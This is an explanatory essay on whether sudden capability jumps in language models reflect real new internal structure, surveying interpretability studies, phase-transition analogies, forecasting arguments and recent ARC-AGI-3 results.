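IAIFI, a research institute for artificial intelligence and physics, summarises work in which some networks learned a clock-like procedure for modular addition and others learned different or more complicated ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that, despite these differences between neurons, networks of several designs all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also reports similar structures across hundreds of learned circuits.

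If these later papers are right, the same high-level description applies to networks whose neurons behave differently. Wilson treats this kind of independence from lower-level details as evidence that a higher-level feature is distinct from its base. But whether two networks count as using the same mechanism depends on how coarse a description one chooses.

Which mechanism a network learns may be predictable. IAIFI describes other work in which networks started with many competing representations of the numbers, and researchers could predict from early signs which ones would survive.

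### Othello-GPT and the bag of heuristics

The board game Othello is a richer test than modular addition, which has a simple rule for a network to find. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of legal moves without showing it a board. They found that its internal activity still represented which pieces were on which squares.

The position on the board is a good coarse-graining of a game. If two games reach the same position by different routes and the same player is to move, the same moves are legal in both. A network that represents the board may therefore have found summary variables that screen off the order of earlier moves, meaning that once those variables are known, the order adds no information about which moves are legal.

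Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence through compression. They note that it involves no change of scale, so "emergent" does not have its 2022 meaning here. But they cite a later study which claimed that the network's model of the board was a large "bag of heuristics", or narrow rules that each work in particular situations. For example, one rule might be that a certain square changes colour when a player moves to a certain other square and the squares between them are full.

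The sources also disagree about whether the network uses its representation of the board. Freeborn says that Li and colleagues verified the representation through causal interventions, in which they changed the network's internal activity and checked how its predictions responded. Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that the representation produces the network's legal moves. These judgements do not quite contradict each other, since an intervention can show that a representation affects the predictions without showing that it is their main cause.

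A separate problem is that a network could track the board correctly with a "bag of heuristics", meaning thousands of narrow rules. The board would then summarise what the network represents but not explain how the network computes it, and it would be a poor guide to what the network does in unusual positions where the rules fail.

### Why patchworks may be common

Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, argues that researchers should expect patchworks like this. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that they can even memorise random labels. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it tends to find solutions that work for some cases before a rule that covers all of them. Once a patchwork gives good enough predictions, ordinary training provides little pressure to replace it. Freeborn's resulting claim, the Fractured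 Understanding Hypothesis, is that deep learning systems typically understand things in disconnected pieces.

He thinks that a network can find a unified mechanism if training keeps favouring simple solutions and the task has a simple rule that the network can represent. Modular addition met both conditions. Without weight decay, the network would have kept memorising indefinitely.

Language models learn arithmetic in less favourable conditions, because sums are a small part of their training text and tokens can split numbers in awkward places. Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models, too, use a bag of heuristics to do arithmetic. For instance, some neurons activate when one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

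The difference between a patchwork and a general rule is partly one of degree. A complete table of sums for whole numbers below 1,000 would need a million entries, one for each ordered pair. The method that children learn needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a procedure for carrying. A few thousand heuristics would fall in between, but they would still compress the table a great deal, and a neuron that responds to a range of numbers is itself a modest coarse-graining. GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 per cent on three-digit addition could have come from a general procedure, more and better heuristics, or a mixture of the two.

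Freeborn concludes that scale alone will not produce unified understanding, because "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork". This may be too strong. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with weight decay, and large training runs contain so much text that it is hard to store every case separately, so language models do face some pressure to find simpler solutions. Freeborn can reply that this pressure is not specific to arithmetic. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with small models, the larger ones more often learned to add numbers longer than those in training, which suggests that they were more likely to find a general method, at least when they trained only on addition.

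The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis allows that networks can have some understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn argues that they often have internal models that track real regularities and support reliable predictions, even if these models are only weakly unified. Beckmann and Queloz (2026) observe that a single language model handles different tasks by "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms". The same model could therefore have a compact mechanism for one ability and a patchwork of mechanisms for another, even if the scores for both rose equally steeply.

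## Does scaling a model resemble a phase transition?

If making a model larger can replace a patchwork of rules with a single mechanism, the change might resemble iron becoming magnetic as it cools. Steinhardt called sharp changes in machine learning "phase transitions", and many researchers now use the term. Anderson's physics has already been applied to one kind of neural network. In *Emergence*, McKenzie describes a network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982, which can recall a whole memory from part of it. Mathematically, the network is essentially a model of a magnet. Hopfield drew on Anderson's work on spin glasses, which are disordered magnets whose spins freeze in irregular directions. Language models have a different design, so Hopfield's network doesn't settle whether the physics applies to them.

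### What physicists look for

Physicists describe a phase transition with a control parameter, which they vary, and an order parameter, which measures how organised the system is. For a magnet, these are temperature and magnetisation. For a capability jump, the obvious candidates are scale and test score, but neither fits well.

Krakauer and colleagues point out that temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" can mean a huge number of weights, a huge amount of text, or both, each with highly interdependent parts. But temperature also summarises the motion of countless atoms, so complexity alone does not disqualify scale. Temperature works as a control parameter because a magnet in equilibrium has the same strength however it reached that temperature. Two models with the same number of parameters, by contrast, can score very differently because of their training text or even their random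 seed. Physicists often have several control parameters (the boiling point of water also depends on pressure) and vary them one at a time, which AI researchers could also do.

A test score is also a poor order parameter. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues argue in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) that an order parameter should detect the formation of a specific structure, as physicists detect a crystal by measuring how regularly its bonds line up. A test score only counts correct answers, and it can jump because of how the answers are marked.

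Many phase transitions break a symmetry. Neural networks have a symmetry, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Training breaks it by giving the units different roles. But this happens in small models too, so it doesn't explain why only the large ones can add. That doesn't rule out a phase transition, because some phase transitions, such as boiling, break no symmetry.

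Different materials behave alike near their critical points. Capability jumps occur at different sizes in different model families, just as different metals lose their magnetism at different temperatures. This variation is consistent with a phase transition, but the curves should have the same shape close to the transition. Only two of the eight GPT-3 models scored above 1 per cent on three-digit addition, which is far too few to measure a shape. Even a perfect match would reveal little about the mechanism. *What is emergence, after all?* notes that very precise measurements of large-scale behaviour usually can't identify a unique microscopic theory.

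### Size on the horizontal axis

The biggest difference is that a phase transition in physics happens as temperature or some other variable changes, and making the system larger sharpens the transition. In a plot of test scores against scale, the variable that changes is size.

When a magnet is kept slightly above its critical temperature, its typical magnetisation shrinks steadily towards zero as the number of atoms grows, with no jump at any size. Anderson's series of molecules had no sharp break either.

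*What is emergence, after all?* calls the arrival of abilities such as arithmetic in large models a "digital analogue" of temperature, a property that makes sense only for large collections of particles. But it also gives the uncertainty in a system's temperature as roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of particles. The uncertainty is about 10 per cent for 100 particles and 1 per cent for 10,000, so temperature becomes well defined gradually as the number of particles grows.

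Size can still produce a jump if it changes another quantity that controls a transition. For example, a single artificial unit with N adjustable weights may have to sort P random inputs into two classes, with each input's label chosen by a coin toss. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic result that such a unit can learn about two labels per weight. For inputs in general position, the chance that some setting of the weights gets every label right equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 coin tosses.

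| Labels per weight | 10 weights | 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 15% | under 0.1% |

Physicists look for this pattern. The control parameter is the number of labels per weight, and the transition at 2 is sharper for the larger unit.

If the number of labels stays at 150 while the unit gets more weights, its chance of success rises from below 1 per cent with 60 weights to 50 per cent with 75 and above 99 per cent with 90. Someone who plotted success against the number of weights would see a sudden jump at 75 without knowing why it happened there.

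A jump in a scaling plot can therefore come from a real phase transition, but the plot alone isn't enough to show that it does. Researchers would have to find the quantity that corresponds to labels per weight and check that the transition sharpens as models grow. The threshold that Gu and colleagues found for memorising invented biographies may be a real phase transition, since it depended on both model size and the biographies' share of the text.

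### Structures that form during training

The best evidence for new structure comes from studies that track a model of fixed size during training. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, from three random seeds. They studied its attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "ugly" to "nests" and another "builds" to "nests".

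Between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss fell steeply. As this drop began, the links in the model's attention heads suddenly started to match the grammar of the sentences. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones. The changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the abruptness.

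Chen and colleagues tested whether the grammatical links mattered by penalising the model for making them. Neither change then clearly occurred, and the model did not develop the more complex grammatical abilities. Rewarding the links throughout training helped at first but made the model worse later. Penalising them for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. They concluded that the links compete with another useful strategy that the model can learn.

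This supports the ontological reading, on which a capability jump reflects real new structure, because an internal structure formed before the ability appeared, and blocking that structure also blocked the ability. But the penalty used to block it may also have harmed the model's grammar more directly, by discouraging the model from using informative words. Krakauer and colleagues consider the study a candidate case of emergence because the new structure seems to allow a simpler description.

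It is less clear that this was a phase transition. Chen and colleagues use the term interchangeably with "breakthrough", which they define as the point where a curve bends upward most sharply. By that definition, a score that goes from 50 to 52, 56 and 58 has a breakthrough at 52. They also studied only one size of model, so they could not check whether the change becomes sharper in larger ones.

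Lubana and colleagues came closer to the kind of theory physicists use. They invented a language with a grammar and rules about which words go together, so a sentence could describe a man walking but not a telephone walking. They trained a small transformer to write sentences in this language, unscramble shuffled sentences, and build sentences containing given words.

The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which verbs fit which subjects and objects, and its scores on the other two tasks jumped shortly afterwards. Later, it began to learn which descriptions suited which things, and its accuracy rose from about 15 per cent to 30–35 per cent. Memorising the pairs it had seen would have given at most 20 per cent, so it must have inferred some it had never seen.

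Lubana and colleagues explained this last change with percolation, the theory of how scattered links join into large clusters. Things and properties can be drawn as dots, with a line between any two that appear together in the training text. If "man" appears with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" appears with "walk", a chain of lines connects "lawyer" to "stoic". With few lines, the dots form many small clusters. Above a threshold, one cluster contains a large share of the dots, and the model could in principle infer many new pairs.

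For E things and K properties, the threshold is about √(E × K) lines. One class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so its threshold was about 400 lines out of a possible 162,000. With four times as many properties, the threshold would double to about 800. The model started to generalise later when the researchers added properties, and they report that the theory predicts the delay.

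This theory has a control parameter (the proportion of pairs in the training text), an order parameter (the size of the largest cluster) and a transition that sharpens as the number of dots increases. But the dots represent the contents of the language rather than parts of the network, so a larger model would not sharpen the transition. The theory describes which pairs one could infer from the text, but doesn't identify how the network infers them. It is therefore a reason to expect a threshold in learning, but only indirect evidence of a new mechanism inside the model.

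Later work has applied the term more freely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that models abruptly learned to write longer words during training. It claims that Anderson's thesis "legitimizes the expectation" of abrupt changes that nobody could predict from isolated neurons. Anderson's argument gives a reason to expect that we will need new concepts to describe large systems. But he derived sharp transitions from a theory about large bodies of matter, so his argument gives no reason to expect a network to change abruptly.

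### Temperature and generated text

A trained model has a setting, T, that works much like physical temperature. When the model picks its next token, a program can raise each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At T = 0.5 these become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the model usually picks the most likely token. At T = 2 they become 47, 33 and 19 per cent, so its choices are more random.

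Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated texts at many temperatures with a 160-million-parameter model from the Pythia family. They labelled each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicted another further along. At a temperature of 0.4, the text was repetitive and the correlation levelled off above zero at long distances. At 1.6, the text was incomprehensible and the correlation decayed quickly. At 1, the correlation fell as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about −0.2, so at ten times the distance it was about 63 per cent as strong. Human writing shows a similar power law.

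When Nakaishi and colleagues added up the correlations across a text, the total kept growing with the length of the text at temperatures below about 1, but levelled off at higher temperatures. Longer texts separate the two phases more clearly, as larger magnets do. The relevant size here is the length of the text rather than the size of the model, and larger models gave similar results. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they conclude that natural language itself lies near a critical point.

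Some of this is unsurprising, because the model's output should be most like human writing at T = 1, where it uses the probabilities it learned from human text unchanged. The more interesting result is that the repetition becomes unlimited just below that temperature. Other studies give reason for caution about similar results. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found a change near T = 0.5 that it describes as perhaps only a crossover, a gradual change between two kinds of behaviour. A simple program that picked words by their overall frequency, ignoring context, showed the same change. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports power laws in artificial languages with no apparent critical temperature, so a power law may not be enough to show that a language is critical.

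Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so the transition from repetition to nonsense must be a change in the organisation of the text rather than new structure in the network. But Nakaishi and colleagues also found that the transition was absent in a model trained for only 16 steps and appeared after about 100. This suggests that the weights had by then encoded something new about language, though the finding doesn't show what.

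### Specialisation and cooperation among units

Ido Kanter, a physicist at Bar-Ilan University, compares neural networks with Anderson's physics in *More is different in AI* (2026). He argues that training breaks the symmetry between a network's units, so they specialise and achieve more together than they could separately. In Bar-Ilan University's summary, *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026), the lesson is that AI is powerful because its parts specialise and work together, not just because it is big.

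Rosner, Kanter and colleagues report related experiments on a small version of BERT. They blocked the output of some of the 12 attention heads in its last block and counted how many different tokens the model could still predict correctly at least once. The average was 3,507 with one head active and 9,867 with two, more than twice as many. With all 12 active, it was 23,188. Testing each of the 12 heads alone and pooling the results gave only 13,243 different tokens, so the heads seem to cooperate.

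The symmetry is real too. If all the heads in a layer started with identical weights and training involved no randomness, they would stay identical, and 12 heads would be no better than one. Random starting weights let them diverge, much as a slight chance alignment can decide which way a cooling magnet points. But a magnet's symmetry breaks only below a certain temperature. Rosner and colleagues showed broken symmetry, but they did not show a phase transition, because they did not vary anything to find a point at which specialisation begins.

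The experiments also can't separate specialisation from scale, because they compare parts of one trained model rather than models of different sizes. Both explanations could be correct, since a larger model has more units that can specialise. Rosner and colleagues note that they used only one model design, a small training set and one classification task.

Kanter's title continues "More is the same in physics", which gives Anderson's slogan a new meaning. In an ordinary magnet, one spin shows which way the whole magnet points, so looking at more spins adds nothing. In a spin glass, even many spins give no information about the overall state. Kanter counts both as "more is the same" because extra parts add no information, whereas each extra unit in a network adds information about its task. Anderson meant instead that large collections behave in ways that a few particles do not. An ordinary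 magnet is a good example of Anderson's point, even though one spin shows its direction.

These results give the ontological reading some support, because specialised, cooperating heads are a kind of internal organisation. But they do not meet Krakauer and colleagues' minimum requirement, because a count of predictable tokens is not a description in a few summary variables that could replace the weights.

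### Comparing systems of different sizes

*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) examined Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at a range of temperatures and found that their text turned from meaningful to nonsensical at the same temperature. But the kind of transition differed between small and large models, which the paper suggests are "fundamentally different entities". That is a strong conclusion to draw from how text breaks down at high temperatures. The different transitions might reflect a difference in internal organisation, but they would still need to be linked to the tasks on which large models suddenly improve.

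Another approach is to make a trained network smaller. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* removed the weakest connections from deep networks and retrained what was left. Performance collapsed sharply, following scaling laws like those of a continuous phase transition. The pattern seemed similar across network designs and datasets. The proportion of remaining connections is a single control parameter, which avoids part of the problem with "scale". The result suggests a working network depends on its connections collectively. But a network that has lost most of its connections may differ from one that never had them, so this doesn't show what happens when developers train a larger model from scratch.

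Anderson's slogan fits groups of models better than single models, because a group consists of many similar parts. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which randomly paired copies of a model each chose a word and earned a reward if they matched. According to NERDS (2026), one author's research group, larger groups were always more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two copies to about ten thousand. City St George's, a university in London, reports that for one pair of words, groups of six or more settled on the word that the copies individually disliked. The researchers also developed a theory of infinitely large groups, as physicists do for magnets, but it concerns how finished models influence one another, not how a single model gains an ability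 as its developers scale it up.

The closest match for a single network is Guth and Ménard's unpublished work on image processing, in which the pattern of the weights changed at the size where performance began to improve again. A similar test for language models would train models of many sizes from several seeds each, measure an internal structure in them, and check whether it appears at the size where the scores jump. Such evidence is still scarce, so the case that new structure can appear abruptly is much stronger for training than for model size.

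## What each reading permits one to infer

Researchers rarely know whether a capability jump came with new structure inside the model, but developers still have to decide how to forecast the next model's capabilities and how to test and release it. What they can infer from a jump depends on how they read it.

| Reading of the jump | Forecasting | Explanation | Testing before release | Precautions |
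|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underivable in principle | Possible only after a similar case | Stops at an extra law of nature | Nothing can replace it | Extreme care with each new kind of system |
| Surprising to observers | Past methods failed, others may work | None | Run the finished model | Leave room for wrong forecasts |
| Produced by measurement | Forecast the smooth quantity, then convert it | Covers the curve, not the ability | Give partial credit as well as all-or-nothing marks | Act before the all-or-nothing score rises |
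| Real higher-level structure | Good for new inputs, poor for dates of arrival | A mechanism | Look inside and try unusual cases | Allow for uses nobody tested |

An ability that could not be derived from a model's parts might still be predictable. If it depended on one of Broad's extra laws, a developer who had seen the first case could forecast the second. But studying the parts could not replace testing the whole model, and the extra law itself could not be explained further. Nobody has found a language model ability like this, and CSET states that definitions of this kind "certainly do not apply to deep learning".

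If an ability was only surprising, one forecasting method failed to predict it, and another may succeed. The surprise does not explain the ability, but it is a reason to leave room for error. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that standard scaling laws had a median error of 21 points on their tests. Suppose a developer uses such a law to keep a model's score on a dangerous task below 50 per cent. The developer would have to act well before the forecast reaches 29 per cent, because half of the errors are larger than 21 points. Testers can also run the finished model before anyone else uses it, which would reveal even an ability that is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

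If measurement produced the jump, developers can forecast the quantity that changes smoothly and convert it into the score they care about. For a task with ten independent steps, a developer worried about a 35 per cent success rate could set a warning threshold at 80 per cent accuracy per step, when the success rate on the whole task is still about 11 per cent. This reading explains the shape of the curve but not how the model does the task.

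Knowing a model's internal structure helps one explain its behavior better and predict how it will respond to new inputs. With the formula for the network that does clock arithmetic, one can predict its answer to any pair of numbers, including untried pairs, but not when a larger model will acquire a similar mechanism. Testers mainly need to know how far a mechanism extends. A general mechanism may work on harmful tasks that nobody thought to test, while a patchwork of narrow rules may pass the test and fail in an unusual case.

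A jump in ability can fit several readings at once. For example, GPT-3's ability to add surprised people, exact-match scoring made the improvement look steeper, and some structure inside the model presumably produces the sums. It makes sense to take the precautions for every reading that researchers have not ruled out.

### Surprise and new laws of nature

The American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET cites this as an exaggeration and notes that no scientific definition of emergence ever included the claim that models teach themselves. A skill can surprise forecasters without being something new in nature. Chemical bonding, for example, seemed to need its own laws until quantum mechanics explained it.

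A surprising result is still evidence about which forecasting method is better. If one method gave the result a 1 per cent chance and another gave it 20 per cent, the result raises the odds in favour of the second by a factor of 20. But a result supports a hypothesis in this way only if the hypothesis made it more likely beforehand. The idea that large networks obey an extra law of nature does not imply any particular probability that GPT-3 would score 80 per cent on three-digit sums, so the surprise does not support that idea over more ordinary explanations.

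### "It only predicts the next token"

Next-token prediction is a fair description of how a language model produces text. Other people infer from it that the model's abilities are not real, but this follows only if a correct account of the basic operations leaves nothing else to discover. Anderson denied that when he separated reduction from construction. A ruler, for example, is rigid even though everything in it obeys the laws of atoms.

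Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a more careful case against saying that these models "know" or "believe" things. When someone prompts a model with "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and it continues with "Burundi", Shanahan thinks the person has really asked which words tend to come next in human text. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is.

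Shanahan considers the reply that training may have produced emergent mechanisms that we should describe as knowledge or belief. He doesn't deny that a model could contain new mechanisms, but he objects that belief requires some way of telling truth from falsehood, and a bare model has nothing outside its text to check against. He leaves open that a larger system built around a model could have beliefs, especially if it can revise them in response to evidence from the world.

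Shanahan accepts that his argument does not settle whether models can reason, because logic works the same way whatever it is about. Anyone who accepts that all blips are red and that Zog is a blip can conclude that Zog is red, without knowing what a blip is. Addition also doesn't depend on what is being added, so his argument gives no reason to deny that GPT-3 could add. But he would fully trust a bare model's reasoning only if someone reverse-engineered the model and found a mechanism that follows the rules of logic.

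Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, criticise what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model can't reason because its training rewarded it for predicting tokens. They say this overlooks the further training that developers usually give a model after the token-prediction stage, for example to give answers that people prefer. They add that the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does, just as a student who studies only to pass an exam may still learn chemistry.

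Shanahan comes close to this fallacy when he writes that a bare model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". His answer to the point about further training is that it still leaves a model of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters like. But he holds that the finished product matters more than the process that made it, and Millière and Buckner would agree. The remaining dispute is about what belief requires, and one can decide whether a model adds numbers without settling it.

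Millière and Buckner do not treat a test score as proof that a model has or lacks an ability. A model may score well because it saw the questions in training or relied on superficial cues, and it may score badly because of some unrelated obstacle. They recommend looking inside the model, and would say that it represents something only if its internal activity carries the information and the model uses it. For example, to show that a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers can train a probe to read this from the model's activity. They can then erase the information and check whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb forms.

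The model's errors allow a further test. If it wrongly writes a plural verb, the probe should read "plural", and changing the activity to "singular" should correct the verb. Researchers could run the same test on the carried one in addition, which GPT-3 sometimes omitted. Success would be good evidence that the model carries digits when it adds, which correct answers alone can't show.

### Jumps that disappear under another metric

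CSET reports that the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives considered the 2022 paper "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" after Schaeffer and colleagues published their objection. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that there is nothing to worry about, because the jump still matters when only complete success is useful, as it may be for an attacker trying to break into a computer.

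A model with a low all-or-nothing score can still pose a risk if it can try many times. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This matters whenever failed attempts have little consequence and success is easy to recognise, as may be the case when someone searches a program for flaws.

A smooth metric also helps with prediction only if someone chooses it in advance, and CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth metrics after they had seen the jumps. Its example is a RAND Corporation study in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The models then available did not seem to help. It is hard to say which gradually changing quantity would have predicted the scale at which a model would start to help.

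### Steinhardt's argument from past surprises

Steinhardt's 2022 essay gives a more general reason to expect surprises. He argues that future AI systems will differ in kind from present ones because this has happened repeatedly before. He describes four main cases:

1. **Storage, around 1995.** Cheaper storage made it practical for programs to learn from data. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949.
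2. **Computation, around 2015.** Neural networks with many layers do worse than simpler methods when data and computation are scarce, but far better when they are plentiful.
3. **Learning from examples in the prompt, 2020.** GPT-3 could do this much better than smaller models, although nobody had explicitly trained it to.
4. **Grokking, 2021.** Small networks suddenly generalised long after memorising their training examples.

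Steinhardt infers that extrapolating trends is partly self-defeating. One trend is that new kinds of behaviour appear more and more often, so someone who extrapolates consistently should expect other trends to break. He therefore wants researchers to combine measurement with more philosophical reasoning about future systems.

Steinhardt's claim that the intervals between breaks are getting shorter is weak. The gaps between his cases are 20 years, 5 years and 1 year. If each later gap were a quarter of the one before, infinitely many breaks would have followed within four months of the last case, so the gaps cannot have kept shrinking at that rate. Steinhardt admits that his list probably favours recent and striking cases, though he expects a more careful list to support the same point.

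His cases also differ in kind. Cheaper storage and faster chips changed which methods were practical for researchers, whereas grokking happened in networks of fixed size. And he doesn't count the cases where something grew a great deal and no new behaviour followed, so one can't estimate how often growth leads to new behaviour.

Events since 2022 give the argument mixed support. CSET reports that researchers in Steinhardt's forecasting contests dramatically underestimated in 2021 how well models would do on certain tasks in 2022, but their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. A clear break came in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, had risen little with larger training runs until these reasoning models arrived. This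 fits Steinhardt's forecast that trends would break, but the foundation attributes the change to a new method rather than to scaling up an existing one.

The induction supports a modest expectation that some future systems will do things that current trends don't suggest, but it gives no way to predict which things or when.

### A steady index and a sudden score

A general trend can hold even when the score on a single test cannot be extrapolated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on this index has risen almost in a straight line, at 14 points a year. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year.

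Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, followed a very different pattern. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Of two models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

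The scores rose over time rather than with scale, so this is not a jump in the 2022 sense. Different companies built Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the first is not a smaller version of the second, and some of the improvement may come from new training methods or from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can raise a score by generating huge numbers of similar tasks and training on them, and it argues that this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the two earlier ARC tests. Looking for a jump in the 2022 sense would require training models of several sizes in the same way and giving each of them the test.

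The scoring method also makes the rise steeper. ARC Prize scores a level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent. In a game of five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. A model that finishes only the first two levels, taking twice as many actions as the human, scores 5 per cent for the game, while one that finishes all five in the same number of actions as the human scores 100 per cent.

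The formula is probably not the whole explanation. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more, even in games they could solve. Success in a game is therefore closer to all or nothing than it had anticipated.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard set-up, used for every company, that lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up that also preserves its earlier reasoning. Some news reports compared the higher score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different set-ups. Shanahan's distinction between a bare model and the system around it is useful here, because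 Astra's scores differ by 37 points between two systems built around the same model.

Even the standard scores are not perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. It also announces new standard instructions for the models and says that ARC Prize decided against retesting six earlier models because of the cost. The new instructions may explain some of the early improvement, but they can't explain the rise from 1.5 to 62.7 per cent.

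At the start of June, a forecaster would have seen the best ARC-AGI-3 score triple in about two months, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. At that rate, it would have reached about 8 per cent in September. Epoch's index would not have helped much. Claude Opus 5 did not set a record on the index, and its score of 161.6 was well within the margin of error of GPT-5.6 Sol's 161.1, yet it scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3. (The Decoder attributes Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score to the standard set-up, which discards the model's reasoning after each action.)

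An index that combines many tests can rise steadily while scores on the individual tests jump at different times. The index's steady rise is therefore weak evidence about when a particular ability will arrive, which is what a developer worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to forecast.

### Unpredictability and responsibility

On any weak reading, a developer can't infer that an ability was unpredictable because it is emergent, or that nobody is responsible for it because it was unpredictable. An ability that comes from real higher-level structure may be quite predictable. A developer who can't predict a specific ability can still predict that a new model will probably have some abilities nobody planned, because earlier models did.

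A drug company can't deduce every side effect from a drug's chemical formula, so it has reason to run trials before selling the drug. The developer of a language model is in a similar position and can run the model on any test before release. Even strong emergence would excuse a developer only for the first case of its kind, since after that people would know what to expect.

CSET describes unexpected abilities as "neither magical nor inexplicable" and thinks that scaling laws and continuous metrics have made them easier to predict. It still sees serious gaps, because new training methods, data and prompts keep changing what models can do, and researchers can't predict an ability they haven't thought to measure. Sudden advances carry more risk because they may leave too little time for countermeasures. CSET therefore calls for much more research on measuring and predicting what models can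 do, including their real-world effects as well as their test scores.

It also warns that testing a finished model has limits. Good tests take time to develop, and almost a year passed between GPT-4's release and the trials measuring whether it helped people plan biological attacks. People may also find ways to improve a model after its release without further training, as they did by asking models to think step by step. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it generally can't show that the model lacks one.

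In a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers had built to help models play. In another game it scored 0.0 per cent both with and without the software. Someone who saw only the unaided scores could not have known that the model was close to success only in the first game. A developer who releases a model because it scored low on a dangerous task therefore has reason to repeat the test as such software improves.
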